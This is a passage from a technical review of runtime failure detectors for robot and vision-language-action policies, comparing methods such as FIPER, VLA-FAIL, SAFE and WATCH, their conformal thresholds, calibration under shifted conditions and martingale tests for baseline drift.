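4. Add up these entropies over all the steps in the plan.

Entropy is a better measure here than variance, which is simpler but would penalise a policy for having two good options. Suppose half the plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half put it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the plans are instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 1 cm wide, the variance is about 5 cm² and the entropy is 3 bits. Only the entropy is higher for the second policy, which seems to have no clear plan.

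Treating each step separately keeps the number of samples manageable, but it counts some choices more than once. If the plans differ only in whether they pass left or right, and each stays on its side for eight steps, that one choice adds 8 bits to the score.

FIPER sums each score over a window of recent policy steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their limits at the same step. This rule keeps the conformal bound on false alarms because, in normal conditions, the entropy sum exceeds its limit in at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, and requiring a novel image as well can only make alarms rarer. However, FIPER misses any failure in which the policy is confidently wrong, such as the misplaced blanket in Agia and colleagues' tests.

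### FIPER on five tasks

Three of the tasks were simulated: sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into position. On real robots, one policy folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair under a table. FIPER had 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time |
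|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| FIPER's action entropy alone | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

FIPER had the highest average accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from action entropy. Adding the novelty score raised accuracy by 0.01 or less on each simulated task, by 0.03 on the pretzel task, and from 0.80 to 0.96 on the chair task. The chair task had only 20 test runs, about 13 of them successful, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four fewer false alarms.

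The study also tried an OR rule, which raises an alarm when either sum exceeds its limit, and three kinds of threshold. The whole-run band and the constant threshold both use conformal prediction. The per-step threshold has a separate limit for each moment, like the one that *ReAP* tested. (The paper describes it once as a quantile of the calibration scores and once as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.)

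| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | whole-run band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND | constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| AND | per-step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| OR | whole-run band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR | constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| OR | per-step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

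At every threshold, AND was more accurate than OR. OR caught nearly all the failures but flagged more than half of the successful runs, so it makes sense only where a missed failure could hurt someone or break expensive equipment.

FIPER's main results use the per-step threshold, which the false alarm bound does not cover. This threshold catches more failures than the whole-run band and catches them earlier, but it raises the share of successful runs with a false alarm from 16% to 35%. The study averaged its results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, so 35% is far above the highest target.

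The two conformal thresholds also missed their targets, with false alarm rates of 16% and 13%, partly because most test runs took place in altered conditions, where the bound doesn't apply. FIPER also trained its novelty score and set its thresholds on the same runs, which probably makes the thresholds too low, as with SelfOracle. The real tasks had only ten calibration runs, enough for just the loosest target, 10%.

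The length of the window also matters. In comparisons with a constant threshold, summing over the whole run sometimes improved accuracy but made alarms much later, the same delay that Xu and colleagues found with STAC. Using single steps flagged most successful runs.

FIPER summed one score over a window of 25 policy steps and the other over 50. The longest run of the chair task had only 22 steps, so both sums covered the whole run on that task, where FIPER did best. A whole-run sum can evidently work well if the threshold rises along with it.

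For each method, the study used the window and threshold type with the best average result on the test tasks. Every method got the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but choosing these settings required knowing which runs had failed. An engineer with only successful runs would have to guess them and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

### A measure that rewards early alarms

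These choices were based on timestep-wise accuracy, which averages the share of successful runs without an alarm and a score for failed runs that falls the later the alarm comes. FIPER catches 92% of failures after an average of 30% of the longest allowed run, so its score for failed runs is $0.92 \times 0.70 = 0.64$. It raises no alarm in 65% of successful runs, and averaging the two scores gives 0.65, the highest in the comparison. Action entropy alone scored 0.63 and logpZO scored 0.60.

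The measure gives no credit for a correct alarm at the last step, which makes sense if alarms are meant to prompt intervention. A monitor that classified every run correctly, but only at the end, would score 0.5, the same as one that never raised an alarm or one that raised an alarm at the start of every run. But the measure can also reward indiscriminate alarms. On the pretzel task, PCA-kmeans scored 0.64 even though it flagged 70% of successful runs, because its alarms came after 1% of the run on average. FIPER's novelty score alone had higher accuracy (0.72 against 0.65) but scored 0.55 because its alarms came later.

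Some of those instant alarms can't have been responses to the actual problem. In two of the ten pretzel failures, the experimenters had rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The first camera image doesn't show this change, which becomes apparent only after the robot has laid one end of the rope on the table.

### Asking a vision-language model about each alarm

A fly landing on the table is unusual but harmless. To recognise such cases, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, use a vision-language model. Their monitor, FIDeL, works in three stages:

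1. It divides the camera image into patches and compares their features with those from expert demonstrations. It does this for every moment of the demonstrations and keeps the closest match, so a slow run doesn't look abnormal.
2. It compares each patch's score with a conformal limit for that patch and moment. If more than a chosen share of the patches exceed their limits, it flags an anomaly.
3. It then gives the vision-language model a description of the task, the current image, the matching demonstration image, and a heatmap of the suspicious patches. The model judges whether the anomaly is harmless or a failure.

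The first stage compares images using optimal transport, which matches the patches of one image to those of another so that the total difference between matched patches is as small as possible. Suppose that two patches have feature values of 0 and 10 in the demonstration, and that the values are swapped in the new image. Comparing the patches place by place gives an average difference of 10, while optimal transport gives 0. An object that has moved slightly therefore adds little to the measured difference, but FIDeL may also overlook an object that is in the wrong place. It may similarly miss a robot pressing the right buttons in the wrong order, because every image may look familiar.

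The vision-language model can remove alarms but never add them, so it can't raise the false alarm rate or catch a failure that the first two stages missed. It runs only when there is an anomaly to judge, but frequent anomalies would still slow the monitor.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on ten household and industrial tasks, such as making coffee and measuring a voltage, with a person steering the robot. They also tested it on a soldering task that a learned policy performed by itself. The harmless anomalies included stray screws on the work surface and someone walking past in the background. The failures included a dropped soldering iron and a spilled cup.

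The statistical stages detected anomalies better than logpZO, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.705 compared with 0.652 on the ten tasks, and 0.867 compared with 0.826 on soldering. Detecting failures was harder, and the stages' true negative rate fell by 23% when the researchers counted harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal. Adding the vision-language model recovered much of the loss, giving a true positive rate of 85.8% and a true negative rate of 74.8%, but the model also misclassified a few real failures as harmless.

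These rates are per observation, not per run. FIDeL raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the observations that showed no failure. Unless such alarms are concentrated in a few runs, most successful runs would contain at least one. The calibration sets are also small. With 40 demonstrations, 20 go into the feature comparison. If the rest are split evenly, only ten set the height of the limits, again too few for a 5% guarantee.

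### An alarm from either signal

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also combine a novelty score with an action score, but their monitor raises an alarm when either exceeds its limit. They argue that the two scores catch different failures. The action score may miss a robot that keeps retrying the same movement, because its plans can be consistent, and the novelty score may miss one that starts jerking in an ordinary scene.

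The novelty score measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those it produces on its fine-tuning data. The monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance for each step of the planned action sequence, using a separate mean and covariance for each step, and takes the largest distance as the score. The policies in this study turn random noise into actions, and the noise also affects the features. The monitor always uses the same noise sample so that only the observation can change the features.

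The action score works like STAC with a single sampled plan each time. It divides the disagreement between overlapping plans by the distance the robot moves in that stretch, because an error of a centimetre matters more during slow, precise work. It then smooths the result:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t,$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the new disagreement. Starting from zero, one isolated disagreement of 10 raises the score to 1, which fades to 0.35 after ten more steps. A disagreement of 10 that lasts for ten steps raises it to 6.5. A policy can therefore change its mind once without causing an alarm.

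As in Sentinel, an OR rule weakens the conformal guarantee because the two scores' false alarm rates can add up. Keeping the total to 5% means limiting each score to 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration runs instead of 19.

Seligmann and colleagues compared detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the area summarises it over all possible thresholds. They used two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. The published areas average as follows:

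| Detector | Average area over 12 combinations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| FIPER's action entropy | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| VLA-FAIL's novelty score alone | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| VLA-FAIL's action score alone | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| VLA-FAIL, both scores | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The action score alone did slightly better on average than the combination. As with FIPER, novelty contributed less than the actions. Adding novelty helped on a task with drawers, but for π0.5 on a kitchen task it reduced the area from 0.99 to 0.74. Seligmann and colleagues favour the combination because it was among the best three methods on nearly every task. In simulation, the combination also raised alarms earlier than the action score with X-VLA, but not with π0.5.

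The ranking of detectors also depends on the policy. In the simulated tests, STAC had an average area of 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5. A detector's good results with one robot policy are therefore weak evidence that it will work well with another.

VLA-FAIL added only 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77, while STAC and action entropy, with 32 samples each, were too slow to use in real time. But VLA-FAIL needs the fine-tuning data, which an operator may not have, and it can miss failures where the robot confidently stops halfway or ignores its instructions.

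### Learning from recorded failures

A detector trained on failed runs doesn't have to infer failure from novelty. *SAFE* trains a small network on the last-layer features of a vision-language-action model, using successful and failed runs from several tasks, and then tests it on tasks left out of training. This can work only if failures on different tasks have something in common. In simulation with the model π0-FAST, features from failed runs gathered in one region regardless of the task, because the typical failure was an arm that moved into a strange position. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters, and on a real robot the plotted features showed no clear separation.

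In the simpler version of the detector, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the score $s_t$ is the running sum of these numbers. With $y=1$ for a failed run and $y=0$ for a successful one, the training loss for the run is

$$y\sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y)\sum_t s_t.$$

This pushes every number towards 1 in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones.

*SAFE* uses failed runs to help separate good runs from bad ones, but it still sets the threshold from successful runs alone. To control false alarms, it builds the same kind of conformal band as FAIL-Detect from successful runs on the training tasks, leaving these runs out of the network's training. On tasks left out of training entirely, the false alarm rate was close to its target in two of the five tests and above it in the other three.

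The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest. A detector could therefore get a perfect result just by counting time steps. To prevent this, *SAFE* compared scores at the length of each task's shortest run.

A more basic problem is that the training labels apply to whole runs. If a robot works normally for 60 steps and then drops a cup, the loss treats all 60 as failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, argue that this blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour. Labelling every step by hand would fix it but would take a lot of work, so they reduce the number of runs that a person has to inspect:

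1. Compute a rough failure score for each step from the policy's actions. The score combines the disagreement between successive plans with the size of the planned and executed movements.
2. Train the detector to predict this rough score from the policy's internal features. This needs no human labels.
3. Find the runs on which the detector is least certain, measured by the average entropy of its outputs. An output of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and an output of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20.
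4. Have a person mark the failing steps in those runs only, and continue training on these labels.

Ma and colleagues want the rough score to catch both robots that freeze and robots that thrash about, but it is a weighted sum, so large movements can only push it in one direction. If the weights are positive, a frozen robot gets a low score and looks healthy, while negative weights would make a thrashing robot look healthier. The human labels have to correct this, and they can do so only if the selected runs include the misjudged ones.

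Ma and colleagues also set the final threshold from successful runs. They report that their method improved detection for whole runs and for single steps on LIBERO-10 with three policies.

Labelled anomalies can also be used to set the threshold, which takes much less data than training a detector because there is only one number to choose. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) sets the threshold of its visual monitor by maximising the F-score on a labelled collection. The chosen threshold depends on how common anomalies are in that collection. Suppose a low threshold catches 90% of anomalies and flags 10% of normal images, while a high one catches 70% and flags 2%. If half the images are anomalous, the F-scores are 0.90 and 0.81, so the low threshold is chosen. If 2% are anomalous, the scores are 0.26 and 0.52, so the high one is chosen. A threshold set on a balanced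 collection may therefore be much too sensitive for everyday use. Setting it from successful runs avoids this problem, because the false alarm rate doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

### The two approaches on the same test

*SAFE* tests some detectors that were not trained on failures, including STAC and one that measures the variance of sampled actions, both with ten samples. It also tests logpZO, but in a modified form that trains one network on successes and another on failures and subtracts their scores. The experiments therefore can't show how well logpZO would have done if trained only on successes.

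The table shows the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for tasks that were not used to train the detectors. SimplerEnv is another set of simulated tasks, and the π0 model tested there is an independent reproduction of the original.

| Policy and benchmark | Action variance | STAC | logpZO with failure data | *SAFE*, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 65.4 | not applicable | 52.9 | 73.5 |
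| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 74.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 75.2 | 47.9 | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 67.9 | 62.2 | 74.7 | 84.8 |

Training on failures clearly helped in two of the four tests, but made little difference or gave slightly worse results in the others. Results varied by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points depending on which tasks *SAFE* left out, so the small gaps mean little. Failure data also did not guarantee good results, since logpZO with the same data was close to chance on OpenVLA.

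On the real robot, the failure-trained detector scored 86.8 on familiar tasks and 64.2 on new ones. The best of the other detectors, which also used failures, reached 60.3 on the new tasks. A single-sample version of STAC, which used no failures, scored 38.0, worse than guessing. None of these detectors seems good enough to supervise a robot on tasks it has never done.

The methods also differ in the data and computing time they need. Action variance and STAC need no failed runs, but sampling ten actions instead of one makes π0 take 1.52 times as long to respond and π0-FAST 2.21 times as long. The trained detector adds less than a millisecond, but it needs failed runs for training. For the real-robot tests, this meant collecting 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, 780 in all.

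Failures also get harder to collect as the policy improves. *SAFE* left out one simulated task because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. At that rate, collecting 30 failures would take about 1,500 runs. A shortage of failures may help explain the mediocre result for π0 on LIBERO-10, where the policy succeeded in 85% of runs. Around 31 of the detector's roughly 210 training runs would have been failures, compared with about 97 failures for OpenVLA.

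## When operating conditions no longer match the baseline, 2025 to 2026

A threshold can be right on the day an engineer sets it and wrong a month later. Suppose that a monitor makes one check per run, and that the scores of healthy runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If the workshop then gets new lamps and healthy scores rise by one standard deviation, the rate becomes

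$$1-\Phi(1.645-1) = 1-\Phi(0.645) \approx 0.26.$$

About 26% of healthy runs now raise a false alarm, although the robot works as well as before. The false-alarm rate rises by a larger factor for stricter thresholds, for example from 1% to 9%.

If healthy scores fall by one standard deviation instead, the false alarm rate drops to 0.4%, but the detector also misses more faults. A fault that adds two standard deviations to the score now triggers an alarm in only 26% of runs, down from 64%. An operator would probably notice extra false alarms much sooner than missed faults.

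New objects and lighting change what the camera records. Slower execution can cause false alarms even if the score at each step stays the same. For example, if a monitor adds up scores over a run, and healthy totals average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 11.645 flags 5% of healthy runs. If the robot then takes 20% longer, the average total rises to 12 and the same threshold flags 64% of healthy runs. Wear is harder to classify, because a slightly loose gear is a defect but may not matter for months. An updated policy can change the plans, pace and internal features all at once, so a baseline recorded with the old weights may no longer apply.

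### Faults in the fault-free record

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If the record consists of successful runs, one that succeeded in spite of a sticking gripper becomes part of the definition of normal. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what this does to a conformal threshold. If the calibration set contains $n_0$ normal and $n_1$ faulty runs, then

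$$\text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-F\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $F$ is the average share of the faulty runs with scores no higher than the threshold.

In a record of 90 normal runs and 10 faulty ones, where every faulty score is above every normal score, a target false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at the 96th of the 100 scores. This is the sixth-lowest faulty score, so $F = 0.6$ and the false alarm rate is at most 1.2%. A new fault of the same kind exceeds the threshold only 5 times in 11. If the record contained only normal runs, the monitor would catch every such fault.

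Contamination raises the false alarm rate only if faulty runs tend to have low scores, as runs with a frozen robot might if the score measures erratic movement. Even then the effect is small, with a bound of 5.5% in this example when $F = 1$.

Bashari and colleagues tested this using normal images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and outliers from six other image collections. The table gives average results for a 1% target when 5% of the reference images were outliers.

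| Reference set | False alarm rate | Detection rate relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Without any outliers | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Without the highest 5% of scores | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Without the outliers a person found among the 50 highest scores | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Only the normal images among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0 |

Contamination roughly halved the detection rate. Deleting the highest scores without checking the images raised the false alarm rate to more than three times the intended level, because many of those scores belonged to normal images. Checking 50 suspect images by hand recovered most of the lost detections. Fifty randomly chosen images were too few to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, which requires at least 99.

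A robot's calibration set is often small enough for a person to watch every run. They would notice a dropped part but might miss a motor that has lost a tenth of its power.

### An unchanged threshold on shifted tasks

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how well a threshold survives a change of conditions. Their detector, PFD, came out in June 2026. It estimates how firmly the training data determined the policy's behaviour in the current situation:

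1. Before the run, make four altered copies of the policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights. Keep the copies fixed for the whole run.
2. Each time the robot plans, give the original and the copies the same observation and the same random noise.
3. Compute the variance of each planned movement across the five versions, and average over the plan.
4. Average the last five of these values to get the score. The robot carries out only the original policy's plan.

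If the five versions plan to move the gripper by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm, the variance is 0.004. If they plan 2, 3, 1, 2.5 and 1.5 cm, it is 0.5. Lee and Har expect the versions to agree where training determined what to do and to differ elsewhere. Using the same noise for every version should also help when a policy has two good routes around an obstacle, since the versions will tend to pick the same one.

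The change to a weight matrix with $d$ inputs is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,AB^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are random matrices with only 64 columns each and $\sigma$ sets the strength. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, $A$ and $B$ together hold one-sixteenth as many numbers as the full matrix.

Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because altered conditions can change the robot's pace, and a time-varying threshold would then no longer match the stage of the task. They set it from the highest scores of 50 successful runs in ordinary conditions, with a 5% target. The drawback is that the most uncertain stage of a normal run determines the threshold for all the others.

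They then used the same threshold on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that moves objects, changes their colour, texture or size, or alters the surroundings. The policy was π0.5, and each of the 12 sets of tasks had 500 runs.

| Detector | Average area under ROC curve | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.625 | 0.568 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 |
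| Action entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.814 | 0.712 |
| PFD | 0.866 | 0.760 |

PFD's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.613 to 0.905. The best result came from a set with only 11 failed runs, so it is less certain than it looks. Lee and Har don't report false alarm rates separately, but the false alarm rate and the share of failures missed add up to twice the difference between 1 and the balanced accuracy. That sum averages 48 percentage points and is 77 in the worst set. Lee and Har point out that the 5% guarantee covers only successful runs in ordinary conditions.

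Some of the errors came from the threshold. In one set with altered surroundings, PCA-kmeans scores still separated failures from successes, with an area under the curve of 0.948, but balanced accuracy was 0.682 because the old threshold no longer fell between the two groups. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that area allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 at the best threshold.

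On a real robot arm, Lee and Har calibrated with a green cup and tested with a black one. PFD's balanced accuracy was 0.825, lower than random network distillation's 0.908. With 30 successful and 20 failed runs, 0.825 could mean 13 failures caught with no false alarms or 19 caught with nine false alarms, a difference that would matter to an operator.

The tests also suggest that a detector may need more than a new threshold after its policy is updated. In simulation, the best strength $\sigma$ for π0.5 was 0.6. After Lee and Har fine-tuned the model for the real arm, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the area under the curve was 0.40, worse than guessing. The robot and the task had changed too, so the new weights may not be the only reason. Lee and Har chose $\sigma$ using runs that included failures, which an operator with only fault-free runs couldn't do.

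### Calibrating on deliberate variations

Another approach is to create the expected changes before deployment. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues did this in *SAFECAST* (August 2026) for the failure-trained detector from *SAFE*. They added contrast sets, which are runs where the scene or the instruction changes but the task doesn't. For example, they put an extra object on the table, or reworded "pick up the black bowl" as "lift the black bowl". The policy performs the task again under the new conditions, so its movements can change too.

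During training, contrast sets give the detector examples of success and failure in altered scenes. Their successful runs also help set the conformal band during calibration. For the policy π0 in simulation, the calibration set had 45 successful runs from the original tasks and 53 from contrast sets.

The simulated test used 2,406 runs from LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of LIBERO. π0 succeeded in 1,546 of them and failed in 860. Rajaprakash and colleagues report F-scores rather than false alarm rates, but they state that nearly every version of the detector caught all of π0's failures at every setting. If no failures were missed, an F-score of $F$ implies $2 \times 860\,(1-F)/F$ false alarms. At a 5% target, the F-score rose from 0.845 to 0.914, which implies that false alarms fell from about 316 to about 162.

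| Target false alarm rate | Implied rate, *SAFE* | Implied rate, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |

Contrast sets halved the false alarms at the two stricter targets, but the rates still exceeded those targets. Catching every failure is also less impressive because failed runs in LIBERO last longest.

The real tests used a Franka robot arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. With π0 and a 5% target, the F-score rose from 0.153 to 0.244. If the detector's alarms were at least as accurate as guesses, it caught roughly 9% of failures before and 15% after, with a false alarm rate no higher than that. Averaged over targets from 10% to 90%, SAFECAST's F-score was 0.541, whereas calling every run a failure would have scored 0.732. With π0-FAST the average was 0.805, slightly better than the 0.765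 for calling every run a failure. (The published areas under the ROC curve can't settle the matter, because they cover only the part of the curve between the strictest and loosest thresholds tested.)

Mixing conditions in one calibration set can also make faults harder to detect under some of those conditions. Suppose half the calibration runs come from the old lighting in the first example and half from the new. A threshold of 2.34 then gives an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the average of 1% under the old lamps and 9% under the new ones. Under the old lamps, the monitor now catches the two-standard-deviation fault in 37% of runs, down from 64%. A similar effect may explain why SAFECAST lowered the F-score for OpenVLA in simulation from 0.841 to 0.767 at a 2% target.

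More variety didn't reliably help either. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added coloured lighting, new tabletops and instructions in other grammatical forms, F-scores were generally lower than with only extra objects and simple rewording. They acknowledge that contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee and that the detector may still fail on changes the sets don't include.

### Separate baselines and reweighted runs

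Keeping a separate baseline for each setting avoids the compromise. In the lamp example, a threshold of 2.645 for the new lighting restores both the 5% false alarm rate and the 64% detection rate. But each setting needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% target, so the 12 combinations of three kinds of lighting and four kinds of object would need at least 228 runs. The monitor also needs a way to determine which setting it is in. FAIL-Detect's recalibrated bands generally helped in changed scenes, but some were calibrated on far too few runs.

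Reweighting makes use of the runs an operator already has. If dim light is now more common than it was during calibration, runs recorded in dim light should count for more. Each run gets a weight $w_i$ equal to how common its conditions are now divided by how common they were in the record. The monitor then computes

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where both sums include the new run, and raises an alarm if $p$ is at most the target rate. With equal weights this is the ordinary conformal rule.

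Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration runs took place in bright light and 10 in dim light, and that the robot now works half the time in each. Each bright run gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each dim run gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The ten dim runs then carry half the total weight, and a standard formula gives the set an effective size of only about 36 equally weighted runs. If a new dim run has the highest score of all, its $p$ is $5/105$, or 4.8%, so with a 4% target no dim run could raise an alarm.

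Reweighting can't help with conditions that are missing from the record. It also assumes that a healthy dim run today has the same distribution of scores as a healthy dim run last year, which wear or a policy update would violate. The weights also have to be estimated. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the outputs of a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and updates them as data arrive.

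### Betting against the baseline

An operator can use a conformal test martingale to check continuously whether the baseline needs updating. It ranks each new run's score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, with low values for high scores. If the new runs are exchangeable with the old ones, every value of $p$ is equally likely.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each run that $p$ will be low. Each run multiplies the gambler's money by $1.5 - p$, so a $p$ of 0.1 turns one dollar into 1.40 and a $p$ of 0.9 turns it into 0.60. While the baseline holds, the multiplier averages exactly 1, and no betting scheme can expect a profit. (A martingale is a sequence with this property, that the expected next value equals the current one.) If $M_t$ is the gambler's money after $t$ runs, then

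$$P\big(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

A monitor that sounds an alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it operates. A conformal threshold instead bounds the false alarm rate separately for each run.

When the lamps raise all scores by one standard deviation, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by about 0.21 per run, so reaching 100 dollars takes about 22 runs. The ordinary threshold raises about six false alarms in that time. Waiting 22 runs is slow for detecting a broken gripper but may be quick enough for deciding to recalibrate.

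A gambler who always bets the same way also loses money in normal conditions, typically about 4% per run, because a percentage loss followed by an equal percentage gain leaves less than the starting amount. After 200 normal runs, about a hundredth of a cent is left, and the same change then takes about 65 runs to detect. Page solved the equivalent problem for control charts by not letting the sum fall below zero. Prinster and colleagues spread the money over several bets. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the winnings of many gamblers, each starting at a different time. This procedure has a weaker guarantee. If it raises an alarm at a total of $c$, the average number of runs before a false alarm is at least $c$, but a false alarm will eventually occur.

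*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies betting to a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Each bet is that a neural network can tell recent data from old data. A running total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.46 when the network is right and by 0.54 when it is wrong, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 answers. One monitor checks the camera images and another checks the outputs computed from them. Noise from a failing camera should change the images but not the distribution of the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, whereas a new airport should change both.

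With noisy images, the alarm came after an average of 14.9 samples, close to the minimum, compared with 38.1 for a standard conformal martingale. For a new airport, the averages were 21.7 and 62.8. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials of up to 200 samples without a change. Distinguishing a failing camera from a new airport matters because Hindy and colleagues recommend replacing the camera in the first case, and collecting data and retraining in the second.

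### WATCH

An ordinary martingale raises an alarm even when a change is harmless. WATCH is designed to avoid this by betting on reweighted ranks. It monitors a model that predicts an outcome from inputs, and it requires the true outcome afterwards. One martingale checks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the calibration data. The main martingale then tests whether the reweighted data still match the new prediction errors. If both martingales raise alarms, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

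Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending records, making a harmless change to the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for the most severe one.

The next table gives the average number of cases before an alarm when the relation itself changed. The older method tracks how often the model's prediction intervals miss the true outcome. All three had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

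| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Reweighting therefore cost almost nothing in speed. But if each case were a two-minute robot run, 116 cases would take nearly four hours.

The main theorem assumes that a new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper left this assumption out. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem in the fifth version. They say the assumption holds for the kind of change they tested, so the experimental results remain valid. A robot could easily violate the assumption if each run starts with the objects where the last run left them.

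None of these tests involved robots. A robot version might use the first camera image as the input and the run's highest score as the outcome. An alarm from the main martingale alone would then mean that the robot is behaving differently in familiar scenes, as it would if it had a fault.

### Updating the baseline during use

Some monitors update the baseline continuously so that gradual change doesn't accumulate. A simple choice of baseline is the exponentially weighted moving average from control charts, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the newest score. If scores rise by $r$ per run, the average settles $r/\lambda$ behind them. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.05$ and that ageing lamps raise the score by 0.01 standard deviations per run. After 300 runs the score has risen by three standard deviations but is only 0.2 standard deviations above the moving average, so the false alarm rate is about 7%,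 compared with 91% for a fixed baseline.

If a wearing gear causes the same rise, the numbers stay the same, but the 91% is now the fixed baseline's detection rate, and updating the baseline loses those detections. No choice of $\lambda$ solves this, because slow faults and slow harmless changes produce the same scores. A smaller value catches slower faults but also raises more false alarms about slow harmless changes.

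Conformal martingales can also come to treat faults as normal if each new run is added to the record. After 100 normal and 100 faulty runs, half the record is faulty, so another faulty run no longer looks very unusual. The evidence of a change is strongest just after a sudden one, and a slow change may never produce much evidence.

Updating the baseline with only the runs that raised no alarm excludes the highest scores every time, like the blind trimming that Bashari and colleagues warn against. With normal scores and a 5% target, rebuilding the baseline once from the accepted runs raises the false alarm rate to 9.8%, and doing it again raises it to 14.3%. A person could instead check the flagged runs and return the healthy ones to the record, but this takes some work after every alarm.

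An operator can also keep the original baseline and periodically compare the updated one with it. This shows the total drift in normal behaviour, which the moving average hides. To find out whether the lamps or the gears caused the drift, someone still has to inspect the robot or have it repeat a test movement under the original lighting.

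## Timing of alarms and the value of acting on them, 2026

Even with an up-to-date baseline, an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and acting on it improves the result. Most earlier robot studies were about predicting whether a run would fail. Several from 2026 also compared the time of the alarm with the start of the failure, and one let the robot respond to the alarm.

### Delay and false alarms in one sum

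Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose progress probes compare the estimated share of a task remaining with the usual schedule, describe a good monitor as one that minimises

$$P(T \le H \mid \text{success}) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[T \mid \text{failure},\; T \le H\big],$$

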